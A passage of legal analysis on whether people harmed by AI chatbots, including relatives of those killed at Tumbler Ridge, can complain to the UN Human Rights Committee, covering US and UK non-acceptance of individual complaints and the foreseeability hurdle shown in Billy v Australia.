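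The patients could not take the dispute to the Committee. Individuals can complain only about states that have accepted the Covenant's First Optional Protocol, and the United States has not. When it ratified the Covenant in 1992, it also declared that the main rights were not self-executing, so American courts do not enforce them directly. The Committee can still question US officials about AI when it reviews the country's record. Britain has not accepted individual complaints to the Committee either, although people there can apply to the European Court of Human Rights.

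Canada does accept individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee, so relatives of the people killed at Tumbler Ridge could complain that Canada had failed to regulate chatbot companies, once they had used the Canadian courts. A complaint made before any harm has occurred is harder to win than the Committee's language suggests. Wadud points out that the Committee has said a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. But in *Billy v Australia*, about islanders threatened by rising seas, most members found no violation of that right because the islanders had not shown a real and reasonably foreseeable danger to themselves. A Canadian who feared AI in general would face much the same problem before the Committee as a European does before the European Court of Human Rights.
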